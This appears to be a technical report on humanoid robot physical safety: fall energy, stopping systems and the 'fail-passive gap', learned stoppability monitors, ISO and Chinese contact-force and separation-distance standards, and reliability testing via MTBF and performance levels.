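A bystander has little time to get out of the way of a falling robot. If the 1.3 m rod starts at rest with a lean of 5 degrees, its lean is only about 14 degrees after half a second, and it reaches the floor after about 1.1 seconds. A working controller can react much faster than a bystander. The Chinese motion-control standard allows a cycle of at most 20 milliseconds for whole-body movement. Once the fall is under way, a small lean grows by about 7% in that time, so the robot has many chances to correct it.

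The model leaves out several factors that could make a real fall more or less severe. If a humanoid's joints go limp, its knees may buckle so that it drops nearly straight down. Its mass is not evenly distributed, and its foot may slide. A robot that is already walking has extra kinetic energy (about 18 joules at 1 m/s for the smaller machine), and any box it carries adds mass. If the controller still works, the robot may put out its hands or bend its legs to soften the landing.

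The energy of the fall also differs from the energy a person absorbs. Injury depends on which part of the robot strikes which part of the body, how hard and wide the contact surface is, and whether the person can move away or is caught between the robot and the floor. The calculation roughly indicates the scale of the danger, but a safety standard would need real fall tests.

### The fail-passive gap

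Ding and colleagues built a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's safety system engineers could already certify. In the cell, a Unitree G1 walked between two stations and moved a one-inch cube. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, a light curtain guarded the open side, and the cell had an emergency stop button.

The safety system had to detect that someone had crossed the curtain or pressed the button, decide whether to stop, and make the robot stop. Standard industrial parts did the first two, including a safety-rated Siemens controller that checks itself for faults. The controller sent a stop command over a wireless link to a program on the robot's computer, which signaled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The robot could not start again until an operator reset the system.

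For comparison, the engineers used a published Siemens design for an ordinary machine, in which a pair of monitored contactors (switches) cuts the power. It reaches performance level e, the highest grade in ISO 13849-1, with an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour across the whole chain. The contactors account for 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of that.

The humanoid cell has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the G1 fall. It relies instead on a wireless link, an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing software. Nobody has established how often that combination fails dangerously or how many of its faults it would detect. The engineers call this the fail-passive gap, and they avoid claiming a performance level for the complete system.

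Ding and colleagues also worked out how long a stop takes, using data sheets, configured settings and measurements:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms |
| The safety input registers it | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at up to 192 ms |
| The robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
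| The robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual wireless delay. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system treats the link as lost, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds, and a safety distance should allow for that. Most of the time in both cases is the robot's own stopping time, which engineers can measure but cannot yet certify.

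The delay affects how far away people must be. ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective equipment, assumes that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 m/s. In 1.1 seconds that person covers nearly 1.8 m, which is more than the shorter side of the test cell. The standard also adds an allowance for reaching through the curtain. The robot may be walking towards the person too. *Beijing Daily* reports that the October standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, at which the robot could cover another half metre before it stopped.

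In the one test with published results, the engineers broke the communication link while the G1 was moving. They did this in four ways, including switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, and tried each way three times. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. A robot with about a 20% chance of falling at each stop would still stay upright through all 12 roughly 7% of the time. The test plan also includes 20 to 30 trials each of people crossing the curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, but the paper does not report how often the robot stayed upright in these trials. All the work took place in one small cell with one light object.

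The main conclusion follows mostly from the design rather than the trials, because a safety rating needs failure data for every part of the chain and the balancing software has none. Siemens sells the kind of safety equipment that performed well in the study, which is a reason to want independent replication, but the paper openly describes what that equipment cannot do.

It also identifies a problem that ordinary machines rarely have, which is that braking too hard can make a humanoid fall. A faster stop is generally safer for a robotic arm, but a humanoid's designer has to find the fastest stop the robot can make without losing its balance. That limit changes during each step. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a broad base and can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. A laboratory that tested stops only with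 both feet down would therefore underestimate how long the robot can take to stop.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

If some moments are worse than others for stopping, a robot could try to recognize them in advance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this. Three of the Siemens engineers, Ding, Cui and Wang, also worked on this project, so the two papers are not independent.

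The robot has a fallback controller, separate from the one that does its normal work. When somebody triggers a stop, the fallback controller tries to bring the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For any state *x* of the robot, meaning its posture, movement and location, the researchers define

*V*(*x*) is the probability that, under the fallback controller, the robot reaches that posture within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or exceeding a joint limit.

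A state counts as "stoppable" if the probability *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold. The neural network, or monitor, estimates *V*(*x*) while the robot works. A low estimate is meant to trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which it can no longer stop safely.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding it by trial and error on real robots would damage many of them. The researchers recorded states from a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They loaded those states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether the stop worked. After training the monitor once, they sampled more densely from the parts of the task where it had made its worst errors, and repeated the process.

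The extra focus on difficult states improved detection. In simulation, the monitor detected 87.9% of unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples, compared with 78.3% for a monitor trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples. One trained on 12,564 examples detected 89.2%. On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of unsafe states, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of safe states, which would cause many unnecessary stops in a factory.

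The failure rates are more worrying, though the paper does not dwell on them. About 28% of simulated stops failed when started from the evenly spaced samples, and about 35% failed when started from states recorded on the real robot. Pressing the emergency stop at a random moment in this task would therefore have failed roughly a quarter to a third of the time, at least in the simulator.

Most of those failures were apparently collisions rather than falls. The researchers say that the robot's upper body typically hit something while its legs stayed still. The fallback controller doesn't account for the robot's surroundings, so when it moves the arms to their final position beside a conveyor, they may strike the conveyor or a person leaning in to help. A rule that requires only that a robot stay upright after a stop would not address this danger.

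Because collisions were more common than falls, the accuracy figures are also weaker evidence about falls than they seem. When the researchers increased the grip of the simulated surfaces, the monitor's success in recognizing unsafe states dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet could no longer slip slightly to absorb a sudden stop, and it tended to trip over them. A monitor trained on one factory floor might therefore be unreliable on another.

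Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor could meet SIL 2, a grade on another scale for the reliability of safety functions, because it recognized over 99% of unsafe states at its most cautious setting. This argument is weak. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A score on simulated states does not measure the time between dangerous mistakes, and it does not cover computer faults or broken sensors. At the same setting, the monitor identified only 62% of safe states as safe.

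In the later Siemens paper, Ding and colleagues are more cautious about the same technique. They say such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification, which seems right. The monitor is also not yet connected to the system that would trigger a stop on the real robot, so its practical benefit is untested.

### Stopping and balance in the ISO standards

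"Monitored standstill", which Hartmann and colleagues list among the new functional safety terms in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, comes close to what a humanoid needs. The robot stops with its motors still powered while a safety function checks that it does not move. If it does move, the safety function cuts the power.

A safety function that cuts power when it detects a dangerous movement works for a fixed arm because the arm can stop safely without power. The same function would not work for a standing humanoid, which would fall if its power were cut. A humanoid also has to move slightly all the time to keep its balance, so the function would need to distinguish harmless sway from the start of a dangerous movement.

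Much of the rest of ISO 10218 has the same foundation. Ding and colleagues point out that its methods for slowing or stopping a robot when a person comes near are still useful for deciding when a humanoid should stop, but do not show that it can stop safely. The standard also treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025) and makes the integrator responsible for the safety of the finished installation. An integrator can add contactors and a fence to a robot arm, but cannot add a safe stop to a humanoid from outside if the manufacturer has not built one into the balancing software.

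ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for self-balancing industrial robots, should address the problem more directly, but ISO's proposed scope does not specify how such a robot should stop, how long it may take to stop, or what a fall test should involve. Those details will determine whether the standard closes the fail-passive gap or only requires manufacturers to assess it.

China's drafters face the same choice. They could require a humanoid to reach a stable, unpowered posture, which would fit the existing rules for emergency stops. They could limit the energy of a fall, which would favour shorter and lighter robots and follow the ISO 12100 principle of designing out a hazard before adding protection. Or they could keep people out of the area the robot could hit, which is practical in a factory but would rule out most work in a home.

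The mechanical safety standard will need to distinguish humanoids by how they stay upright, because the Chinese definition includes robots on broad wheeled bases as well as those on two legs. A category 0 stop would make a two-legged robot fall, but it may suit a wheeled robot as well as it suits a robot arm, provided that the wheeled robot does not drop what it is carrying.

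## Physical contact between people and robots

A humanoid has to come within reach of a person to hand them a cup, and has to touch them to help them out of a chair. China's new humanoid standards contain one publicly available number for robots near people, a suggested top speed of 0.5 m/s. Limits on contact force appear in older Chinese standards, which are translations of ISO documents for industrial robots.

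### What the Chinese documents provide

The maximum walking speed of 0.5 m/s near people comes from the voluntary October standards. A *Beijing Daily* article calls it a safety red line but also describes it as a suggested maximum. The standards also expect a humanoid without a load to reach a stable walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground, so a robot that follows both provisions must slow down when it approaches someone. No public account gives the distance at which a person counts as near, or explains why the drafters chose 0.5 m/s. The figure applies to walking, so it does not limit how fast an arm may swing.

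Contact limits would naturally belong in the mandatory mechanical safety standard proposed in December, but MIIT has not published any. The proposed ethics standard would require a user's confirmation before intimate touch, which concerns consent rather than force. 周 and 张 report that humanoids are moving quickly into home companionship, elderly care, medical care and childcare, where they work close to people's bodies. The science ministry's November guidelines single out children, older people and people with disabilities, but the dangers to these groups in Xinhua's summary are over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement, not injury.

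In *工业具身智能安全标准化研究*, a report for China's cybersecurity standards committee, 周睿康, 蔡一鸣 and colleagues (2026) propose a separate standard on safe interaction. They describe a worker in a car plant who cannot predict a robot's next move and ends up pressed against a fixture. They warn that emergency stops and preset electronic fences may react too late when a robot makes a sudden movement autonomously. Their standard would call for adjusting permissions to the situation, rehearsing actions in simulation and fencing off dangerous operations. The report gives no force or distance limits and recommends reusing existing industrial robot standards for safety measurements.

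China adopted four relevant ISO documents before it had any humanoid standards:

| Chinese standard | ISO document | What it provides on contact |
|---|---|---|
| GB 11291.1-2011 | ISO 10218-1:2006 | A robot sharing space with people must meet at least one of three limits: 0.25 m/s, 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of static force |
| GB 11291.2-2013 | ISO 10218-2:2011 | Four methods of collaboration, with little technical detail |
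| GB/T 36008-2018 | ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body, and a formula for a safe distance |
| GB/T 36530-2018 | ISO 13482:2014 | Protective measures for personal care robots, but no table of contact limits |

A company that puts a humanoid in a Chinese factory can already use published force limits. The two GB 11291 standards were published with the mandatory GB label, but the force table is in a voluntary standard. 周睿康 and colleagues define an industrial robot as a programmable manipulator that may be fixed or mobile. A factory humanoid could fit that definition, although the ISO drafters were thinking mainly of fixed arms. All four translations follow ISO editions that ISO has replaced or is replacing. It is unconfirmed whether China is preparing versions of the 2025 ISO texts.

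### Keeping a safe distance

ISO has two main methods for letting people and moving robots share a space. The first, speed and separation monitoring, prevents contact. Sensors track the gap between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. ISO 10218-2:2025 puts the calculation for the minimum gap in a binding annex, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

The protective distance *S* has to cover everything that can happen before the robot comes to rest:

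*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *c*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot has a reaction time *t*ᵣ before it begins to brake, then a stopping time *t*ₛ. It travels a distance *d* while braking, and *c* is a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched arm.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a humanoid approaching at 1 m/s, with an assumed reaction time of 0.1 seconds and an assumed margin of 0.2 m. If the robot slows at a steady rate, it covers half the distance it would at full speed in the same time. The table compares a 0.5-second stop with a 1.5-second stop in which the robot has to take extra steps to keep its balance.

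| Part of the distance | 0.5 s stop | 1.5 s stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.96 m | 2.56 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Protective distance** | **1.51 m** | **3.61 m** |

One extra second of stopping time adds 2.1 m, three quarters of which is the distance the person walks. The real figure could be higher, since a robot that keeps walking at full speed for a second before it can brake would need about 4.1 m.

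The benefit of China's speed limit depends on how quickly the robot can stop. If the robot walks at 0.5 m/s but still takes 1.5 seconds to stop, the distance falls only from 3.6 m to 3.2 m. If walking slower also lets it stop in half a second, the distance falls to about 1.3 m. A standard that limited speed but not stopping time would miss most of the benefit.

A distance of 3.6 m is practical in a warehouse aisle but not in a kitchen, where the robot would rarely be able to move. ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use the person's measured speed instead of assuming 1.6 m/s, so a robot could come much closer to someone sitting still. The robot would then need sensors that reliably detect when the person stands up.

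The formula also does not account for falls. A humanoid 1.7 m tall could stop correctly 1.5 m from a person, then lose its balance and hit them with its head. The protective distance for an actively balanced robot should therefore be at least as long as the robot's reach when it falls.

### Limiting the force of a collision

The second method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force low. The designer starts with the greatest force that a part of the body should bear and calculates how fast a robot may hit it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains how the ISO limits are derived.

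The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents soft tissue. When they collide, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. Conservation of momentum gives this common speed, and the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½μ*v*², where *v* is the speed of approach and

μ = (1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ)⁻¹.

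The effective masses *m*ₕ and *m*ᵣ are the parts of the person's and the robot's weight that take part in the collision. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

For a light robot arm that strikes an adult's chest, take *F* = 280 N, *k* = 25 N/mm, *m*ₕ = 40 kg and *m*ᵣ = 4 kg. Then μ is 3.64 kg, *k* is 25,000 N/m in standard units, and

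*v* = 280/√(3.64 × 25,000) ≈ 0.93 m/s.

The stiffness and chest mass match the ISO table reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). That table gives a force limit of 140 N for quasi-static contact, in which the robot presses on the body slowly or traps it. ISO allows at least twice that force for an impact of under half a second after which the body can move away, and doubling 140 N gives the 280 N in the example.

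At this limit the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules. The 35 kg humanoid in the earlier fall calculation released 223 joules, roughly 140 times as much, so meeting the force limits for an arm does not show that a fall would be safe.

ISO's derivation assumes that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption, because the load on the tissue peaks before any bounce begins. The formula therefore applies more generally, but it still treats tissue as a perfect spring.

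ISO limits pressure as well as force, because the same force does more harm when applied to a smaller area. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which can exceed 1,000 N/cm² and cause sharp pain, with a foam ball that delivers the same energy at under 50 N/cm² and may not hurt. A humanoid with padded palms could therefore pass a contact test empty-handed but fail it while holding a screwdriver.

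The chest calculation cannot be repeated for the head with a different force, because ISO/TS 15066 gives no allowance for brief impacts to the skull, forehead or face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adds a specific risk assessment for contact with the head and face, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

### When the whole robot walks into someone

The 4 kg in the example suits a light arm on a fixed base, but a walking humanoid's torso and legs move too. ISO's simple rule for a robot's effective mass takes half of its total moving mass and adds the mass of whatever it carries. The table applies this rule to a collision with an adult's chest. The 15 kg load is the weight the October standards suggest a humanoid should be able to move in strength tasks.

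| Robot | Effective mass | Highest speed at the chest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light arm on a fixed base | 4 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| 35 kg humanoid | 17.5 kg | 0.51 m/s |
| 35 kg humanoid carrying 15 kg | 32.5 kg | 0.42 m/s |
| 70 kg humanoid | 35 kg | 0.41 m/s |
| 70 kg humanoid carrying 15 kg | 50 kg | 0.38 m/s |

China's suggested 0.5 m/s is almost exactly the limit for a small humanoid with empty hands, though the match may be a coincidence. It is too fast by this measure for a larger robot, or for a small one carrying a heavy box. A single speed for all humanoids is easy to test, but it treats a 35 kg machine and a 70 kg machine as equally dangerous.

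As robots get heavier, the formula's permissible speed for free contact with an adult's chest falls, then levels off at 0.28 m/s. Once the robot is much heavier than the chest, the chest moves away and the robot's exact mass hardly matters. A drafter who wanted one limit for robots of any weight could start with 0.28 m/s.

That reasoning fails if the person cannot move away. If someone is standing against a wall or lying in bed, their tissue absorbs the whole impact. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permissible force for trapped people but does not change the masses in the formula. Zanella and colleagues recommend also treating the trapped person as immovable, so that the calculation uses only the robot's mass. With the lower force of 140 N, the speed limit drops to 0.44 m/s for the light arm and to 0.21 m/s for the 35 kg humanoid, less than half the Chinese figure.

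These results are approximate. The half-mass rule was meant for robot arms, and Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too cautious but missed dangerous effects in some arm positions. Padding and flexible joints would soften the blow. But if an arm reaches forward at 0.5 m/s while the robot walks forward at 0.5 m/s, the hand approaches the person at 1 m/s. The formula uses the speed of approach, so a person who walks into the robot also adds their own speed, which no limit on the robot can control.

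A robot must also keep to its speed limit when something in it fails. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires performance level d for the safety functions of most industrial robots. Small "Class I" robots, whose moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s, need only level b. Ding and colleagues found that the balancing software of walking humanoids has no established performance level, so a maker would have to establish one before relying on force limits.

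Designers can combine force limiting with distance monitoring. Force limiting alone keeps a robot slow even when nobody is nearby, because the limits apply as if contact could happen at any time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that monitor distance while a person is far away and switch to force limits as the person gets closer. A humanoid could walk across an empty room at 1 m/s and approach a seated person at 0.2 m/s, but it would need to start slowing early because it takes a long time to stop.

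### Collaborative applications

Manufacturers sell light robot arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO dropped the term in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and now refers to collaborative applications. An application includes the robot, its tool, the object it handles, its program and the machines around it. The integrator has to assess all of them together.

The change responds to a mistake that Zanella and colleagues warn about. People may believe a cobot is safe by design and then take too few precautions. An arm that passes sponges to a worker may be harmless, but the same arm at the same speed could badly injure the worker if it held a knife. Because the robot is the same in both tasks, a buyer cannot tell from its label which one is safe.

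Hartmann and colleagues show that the new edition gives the integrator much more work. The list of tasks to consider in the risk assessment has grown from 10 to 22 and runs from commissioning to disposal. For applications that rely on force limiting, the integrator has to measure contact forces and pressures. The instruction handbook must give the effective masses, contact areas and body limits used in the design. Hartmann and colleagues expect these measurements to raise costs even for simple applications, and suggest that simulation could eventually replace some of them.

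Assessing each application is a manageable expense for a fixed arm that does one job for years. A general-purpose humanoid is meant to change jobs, perhaps several times an hour. In one morning it might fold towels, carry a kettle and chop vegetables, and each task involves a different object, contact area and danger. If every task counts as a new application, each needs its own assessment. A home has no integrator to do this, and an owner will not measure contact pressure before giving the robot a new instruction.

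A maker could assess the worst case once, using the heaviest load, the sharpest permitted object and the most vulnerable part of the human body, and apply the resulting limit at all times. This is the simplest approach to test, but it could make the robot too slow to be useful. The maker could instead approve a fixed list of tasks and block the rest, although that removes much of the reason for buying a general-purpose machine.

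The more ambitious option is a robot that recalculates its limits as it works, slowing down when it detects that it is holding a knife or that a person is standing against a wall. Zanella and colleagues consider this the ideal, but note that most industrial sites do not have such systems, partly because the technology is not yet reliable enough. The safety argument would also depend on the robot's perception rather than its arm, because a robot that mistook a knife for a spoon would apply the wrong limit even if its arm followed that limit accurately.

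The most realistic basis for early standards seems to be a list of approved tasks with conservative limits for each. China's plan to write standards for particular settings, such as substations and appliance factories, would fit this approach if the drafters specified the tools and tasks as well as the place. Certification rules should cover who has to prove that a new task is safe.

### Home and care robots under ISO 13482

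A humanoid in a home falls under ISO 13482 instead of ISO 10218. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, which fetch and carry; physical assistants, such as powered leg supports; and machines that carry people. Some of these are designed for contact, such as a leg support that has to push on the wearer's leg all day.

The standard allows some contact between people and robots. It calls for designers to identify contact that could cause harm, including collisions, pinching and prolonged strain on the body, and to reduce the risk in the usual ISO 12100 order, starting with a light, rounded and soft design. The hazards include two that rarely matter for a robot arm behind a fence: the robot may make a wrong decision on its own, or a person may not notice a quiet robot approaching from behind.

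ISO 13482:2014 has no equivalent of the 29-part force table, so a maker must choose and justify limits that suit the intended users. This makes sense for a product category that ranges from a wheeled tray to a powered suit, and it allows a maker to set a lower limit for a robot that works with frail patients. However, two companies could choose different limits for the same task, such as lifting someone's arm, and both claim to follow the standard.

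According to the introduction to ISO 13482:2014, later editions might include more complete figures for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women. It is unconfirmed whether the successor does. China's GB/T 36530-2018 is a translation of the 2014 edition and also lacks these figures, so the proposed mechanical safety standard could add them.

### Whether adult limits protect children and frail people

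The ISO force and pressure limits are based partly on an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The other main source was earlier German recommendations on forces with a low risk of minor injury. Both sources cover slow pressure, and ISO multiplied the resulting limits to set limits for brief impacts. ISO/TS 15066 states that the data are limited and that the values may change.

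The best argument for using these limits more widely is that they have a safety margin. Pain normally begins well before injury, so a robot that does not cause pain should not cause injury either. Zanella and colleagues accept this reasoning as a cautious basis for design, and note that good data on mild injuries are largely unavailable. Most knowledge of injury comes from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents.

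The argument is much weaker for frail people. An older person's skin may tear under pressure that a healthy adult would barely notice, and someone with nerve damage may feel no pain until after an injury. A person with severe osteoporosis may break a hip in a fall that began with an otherwise harmless push, so the fall may be a greater danger than the force of the contact.

A designer cannot adapt the adult limits to children by changing only the effective mass in the formula. If a small child's chest had an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40 kg and nothing else changed, the permissible speed for the light arm would rise from 0.93 to 1.05 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily and its tissue absorbs less energy. This higher speed is not a valid limit for children, because a child's chest also needs its own figures for force and stiffness.

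A child is pushed away more easily than an adult, which is itself a danger. If a 35 kg humanoid walks into an adult at 0.5 m/s, the adult's chest would be moving at about 0.15 m/s at the moment of greatest compression, according to the half-mass rule. A child's chest would be moving at 0.32 m/s, over twice as fast, and a toddler who has just learned to walk could easily fall.

Differences in height make the problem worse, because a robot's hand moving 1 m above the floor is at waist height for an adult but at face height for many five-year-olds. If the designer chose the hand's speed using the limits for an adult's abdomen, the hand could hit a child's face at that speed, and ISO allows no brief impacts to the face.

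Researchers could not simply repeat the Mainz experiment on children, because deliberately hurting them would be hard to justify and a very young child could not report when pain began. Zanella and colleagues cite work on the energy needed to fracture infant skulls, but any acceptable limit for a household robot would be far below that energy. Drafters will probably have to set limits for children by judgement, taking the adult limits and greatly reducing them.

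Permissible speed is proportional to permissible force, so if the drafters halved the chest force for frail users, the 35 kg humanoid's limit would fall from 0.51 to about 0.25 m/s, half the speed the October standards suggest. A care robot could work at that speed when helping someone sit up or handing them a glass, but it would be slow at fetching things from another room unless it could reliably detect when nobody was near and move faster.

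## Reliability and testing of the robot and its AI controller

Limiting a robot's speed near people protects them only while its sensors, computer and motors work well enough to keep to the limit. The six national standards that China approved in October 2026 set minimum levels for how well a humanoid perceives, plans, moves and handles objects. None of their published figures limits the rate of dangerous failures, which is the measure used in machinery safety standards.

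### The six October standards

Five of the six standards form the GB/T 48317 series, *Technical Requirements for Humanoid Robots*. The sixth, on simulation test platforms, is separate. All six are voluntary and take effect on 1 April 2027. The table is based on the state broadcaster's summary, *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), and E Lei's interview with *Beijing Daily*.

| Standard | What it covers | Published figures | Bearing on safety |
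|---|---|---|---|
| General specifications | Common terms, the make-up of the body, system architecture | None | Indirect |
| Environmental perception | Functions and performance of the perception system, including touch | None | Indirect: a robot has to detect a person before it can slow down |
| Decision-making and planning | How the robot interprets information and plans a task | At least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information | Indirect: a bad plan can send an arm towards someone |
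| Motion control | How often the robot senses its own state and recalculates its movement | 200 updates a second; 20 ms for the whole body; 1 ms for joints | Partial: a walking robot needs this to balance |
| Manipulation | Dexterous handling, two-armed work, work while walking | 90% success in grasping rigid objects, 85% for soft or fragile ones; loads of 15 kg | Mainly performance, though a dropped load can injure |
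| Simulation test platforms | Platform architecture and test methods | None | Depends on the situations that testers simulate |

The 0.5 m/s walking speed near people is the only published figure explicitly meant to protect them. Some of the others, such as the 1-millisecond joint cycle and the 15 kg load, are recommendations even within the standards.

E describes the figures as minimums and says the drafters reached them through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users. Such discussions are a good way to learn what current robots can do, but are less likely to establish what bystanders need.

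Factories may want much more than the minimum. An official planning template on the Beijing government's website, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, gives the example of a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. The robot has up to 15 seconds for each operation and must succeed at least 99% of the time. At one operation every 15 seconds, a 99% success rate means about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, compared with 192 at a 90% rate.

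A measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, the choice of objects and the lighting. Suppose a robot can grasp only 80% of the objects in a test set. It has a 38% chance of succeeding at least nine times in ten attempts, and so appearing to meet the 90% requirement, but a less than 1% chance of succeeding at least 90 times in 100 attempts.

Drafting of a separate series of seven national standards on test methods began only on 13 August 2026, 朱雨蒙 (2026) reported in *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动*. Its topics include perception, planning and motion control. The October requirements will probably take effect before these methods are ready. Testers can already use YD/T 6770-2026, a voluntary industry standard for embodied AI that took effect on 1 June. According to 郭倩 (2026) in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, it covers how to set up test environments, build a library of tasks, run the tests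 and calculate the results.

YD/T 6770 covers both simulated and real-world tests, and a good assessment needs both. In simulation, a laboratory can run a robot through thousands of identical situations, including a child stepping in front of it, without hurting anyone. But the results are only as accurate as the simulation's models of the floor, motors and people. Sun and colleagues' stop monitor became much less accurate when they changed the grip of the simulated surfaces.

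### Doing a task reliably and failing safely

A robot can be more reliable at a task than another robot but fail less safely. For example, one household robot might deliver hot tea 99 times in 100 but spill it on someone the other time, while another delivers it 90 times in 100 but puts the cup down and asks for help whenever its grip is uncertain.

A test that counts only successful deliveries favours the first robot. It may also encourage designers to make a robot carry on when it should stop, because a cautious stop and a spill both count as failures. A safety test would record how each failed attempt ended, such as whether the robot kept hold of the cup, dropped it on the floor or dropped it on a person. The published grasping requirements of 90% and 85% do not distinguish between these outcomes.

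MIIT's new grading standard, SJ/T 12355-2026, also measures ability, rating humanoids from L0 to L5 on perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and collaboration and interaction, 中金在线 reports. National guidance may still follow, even though the earlier project was cancelled. Gasgoo reported in October that a guidance document on grading embodied intelligence had reached the approval stage.

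The industry is paying more attention to steady performance. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, the Beijing centre's Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds. E told *Beijing Daily* that the priority now is to turn fast running into dependable work. Dependable robots would help customers, and would also benefit bystanders if they fell or dropped things less often. However, a low failure rate does not show what happens when a robot does fail.

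### Mean time between failures

Engineers often measure the reliability of a repairable machine by its mean time between failures, or MTBF:

MTBF = total operating time / number of failures.

If ten robots work for 600 hours each and have 12 failures between them, their mean time between failures (MTBF) is 500 hours. This is a group average, so it doesn't mean that each robot will run for 500 hours before it fails. MTBF also doesn't measure how long a robot will last. Ten robots that work well for 600 hours provide little evidence about how they will perform after 5,000 hours, when gears and cables have worn.

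China has a national method for calculating the average time industrial robots work between failures, set out in the National Standardization Administration's *Industrial robot mean working time between failures Calculation method* (2023). In August 2025, a working group proposed a method for humanoids as a voluntary association standard, put forward by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association. According to the group's drafting notes for *人形机器人平均无故障工作时间测试与评定* (2025), no reliability standard for humanoids existed. It is unconfirmed whether the association has published a final version.

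Under the draft, a laboratory selects sample robots, sets their workload and environment, and may use harsher conditions to make faults appear sooner. It checks the robots' functions, then classifies and weights each failure. The laboratory then accepts or rejects the robot model and calculates a lower confidence limit for its mean time between failures (MTBF).

Reliability testing can take many hours. The draft cites GJB 899A, a Chinese military standard for reliability tests. One plan in that standard requires a total test time of 4.3 times the MTBF that the maker wants to demonstrate, and allows at most two failures. To demonstrate an MTBF of 1,000 hours, five robots would each need to run for 860 hours, or about 36 days without a break. A product with a true MTBF of 1,000 hours would have about a 20% chance of passing, compared with about 83% for a product with an MTBF of 3,000 hours.

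The working group tried its test method on one model, AgiBot's A2, and concluded that the method was repeatable and reproducible. A trial on one model is weak support for that conclusion, particularly because AgiBot helped with the trial and belonged to the group, along with Unitree, UBTech and other makers. Trials on several models in different laboratories would be more convincing.

Weighting the failures also creates a safety problem. If a laboratory counted a fall as one failure and a software restart as a tenth of a failure, ten restarts would count the same as one fall. This could be reasonable for a factory manager concerned about lost production, but someone concerned about injuries could not tell from the total how many falls occurred.

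Robots that fail less often can still be more dangerous if their failures are more harmful. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, accumulates 20 million hours. With a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 500 hours, the fleet would fail 40,000 times a year, which would be a nuisance but might injure nobody if every robot sat down safely. With an MTBF of 5,000 hours, it would fail only 4,000 times a year, but those failures could injure people if each one caused a fall.

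### Performance levels and dangerous failures

For safety functions, ISO 13849-1 uses the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D). A failure is dangerous if it can stop the safety function from working when needed. For example, a light curtain fails dangerously when it no longer detects a hand, whereas stopping the robot for no reason is a safe failure.

Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFH_D. The last column applies these ranges to the same 20 million hours of work.

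| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 200–2,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 60–200 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20–60 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2–20 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.2–2 |

ISO 10218-1:2025 requires level d for the safety functions of most industrial robots. At that level, the fleet could therefore have up to 20 dangerous failures a year. A fleet of this size is realistic, since 郭倩 reports that Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025.

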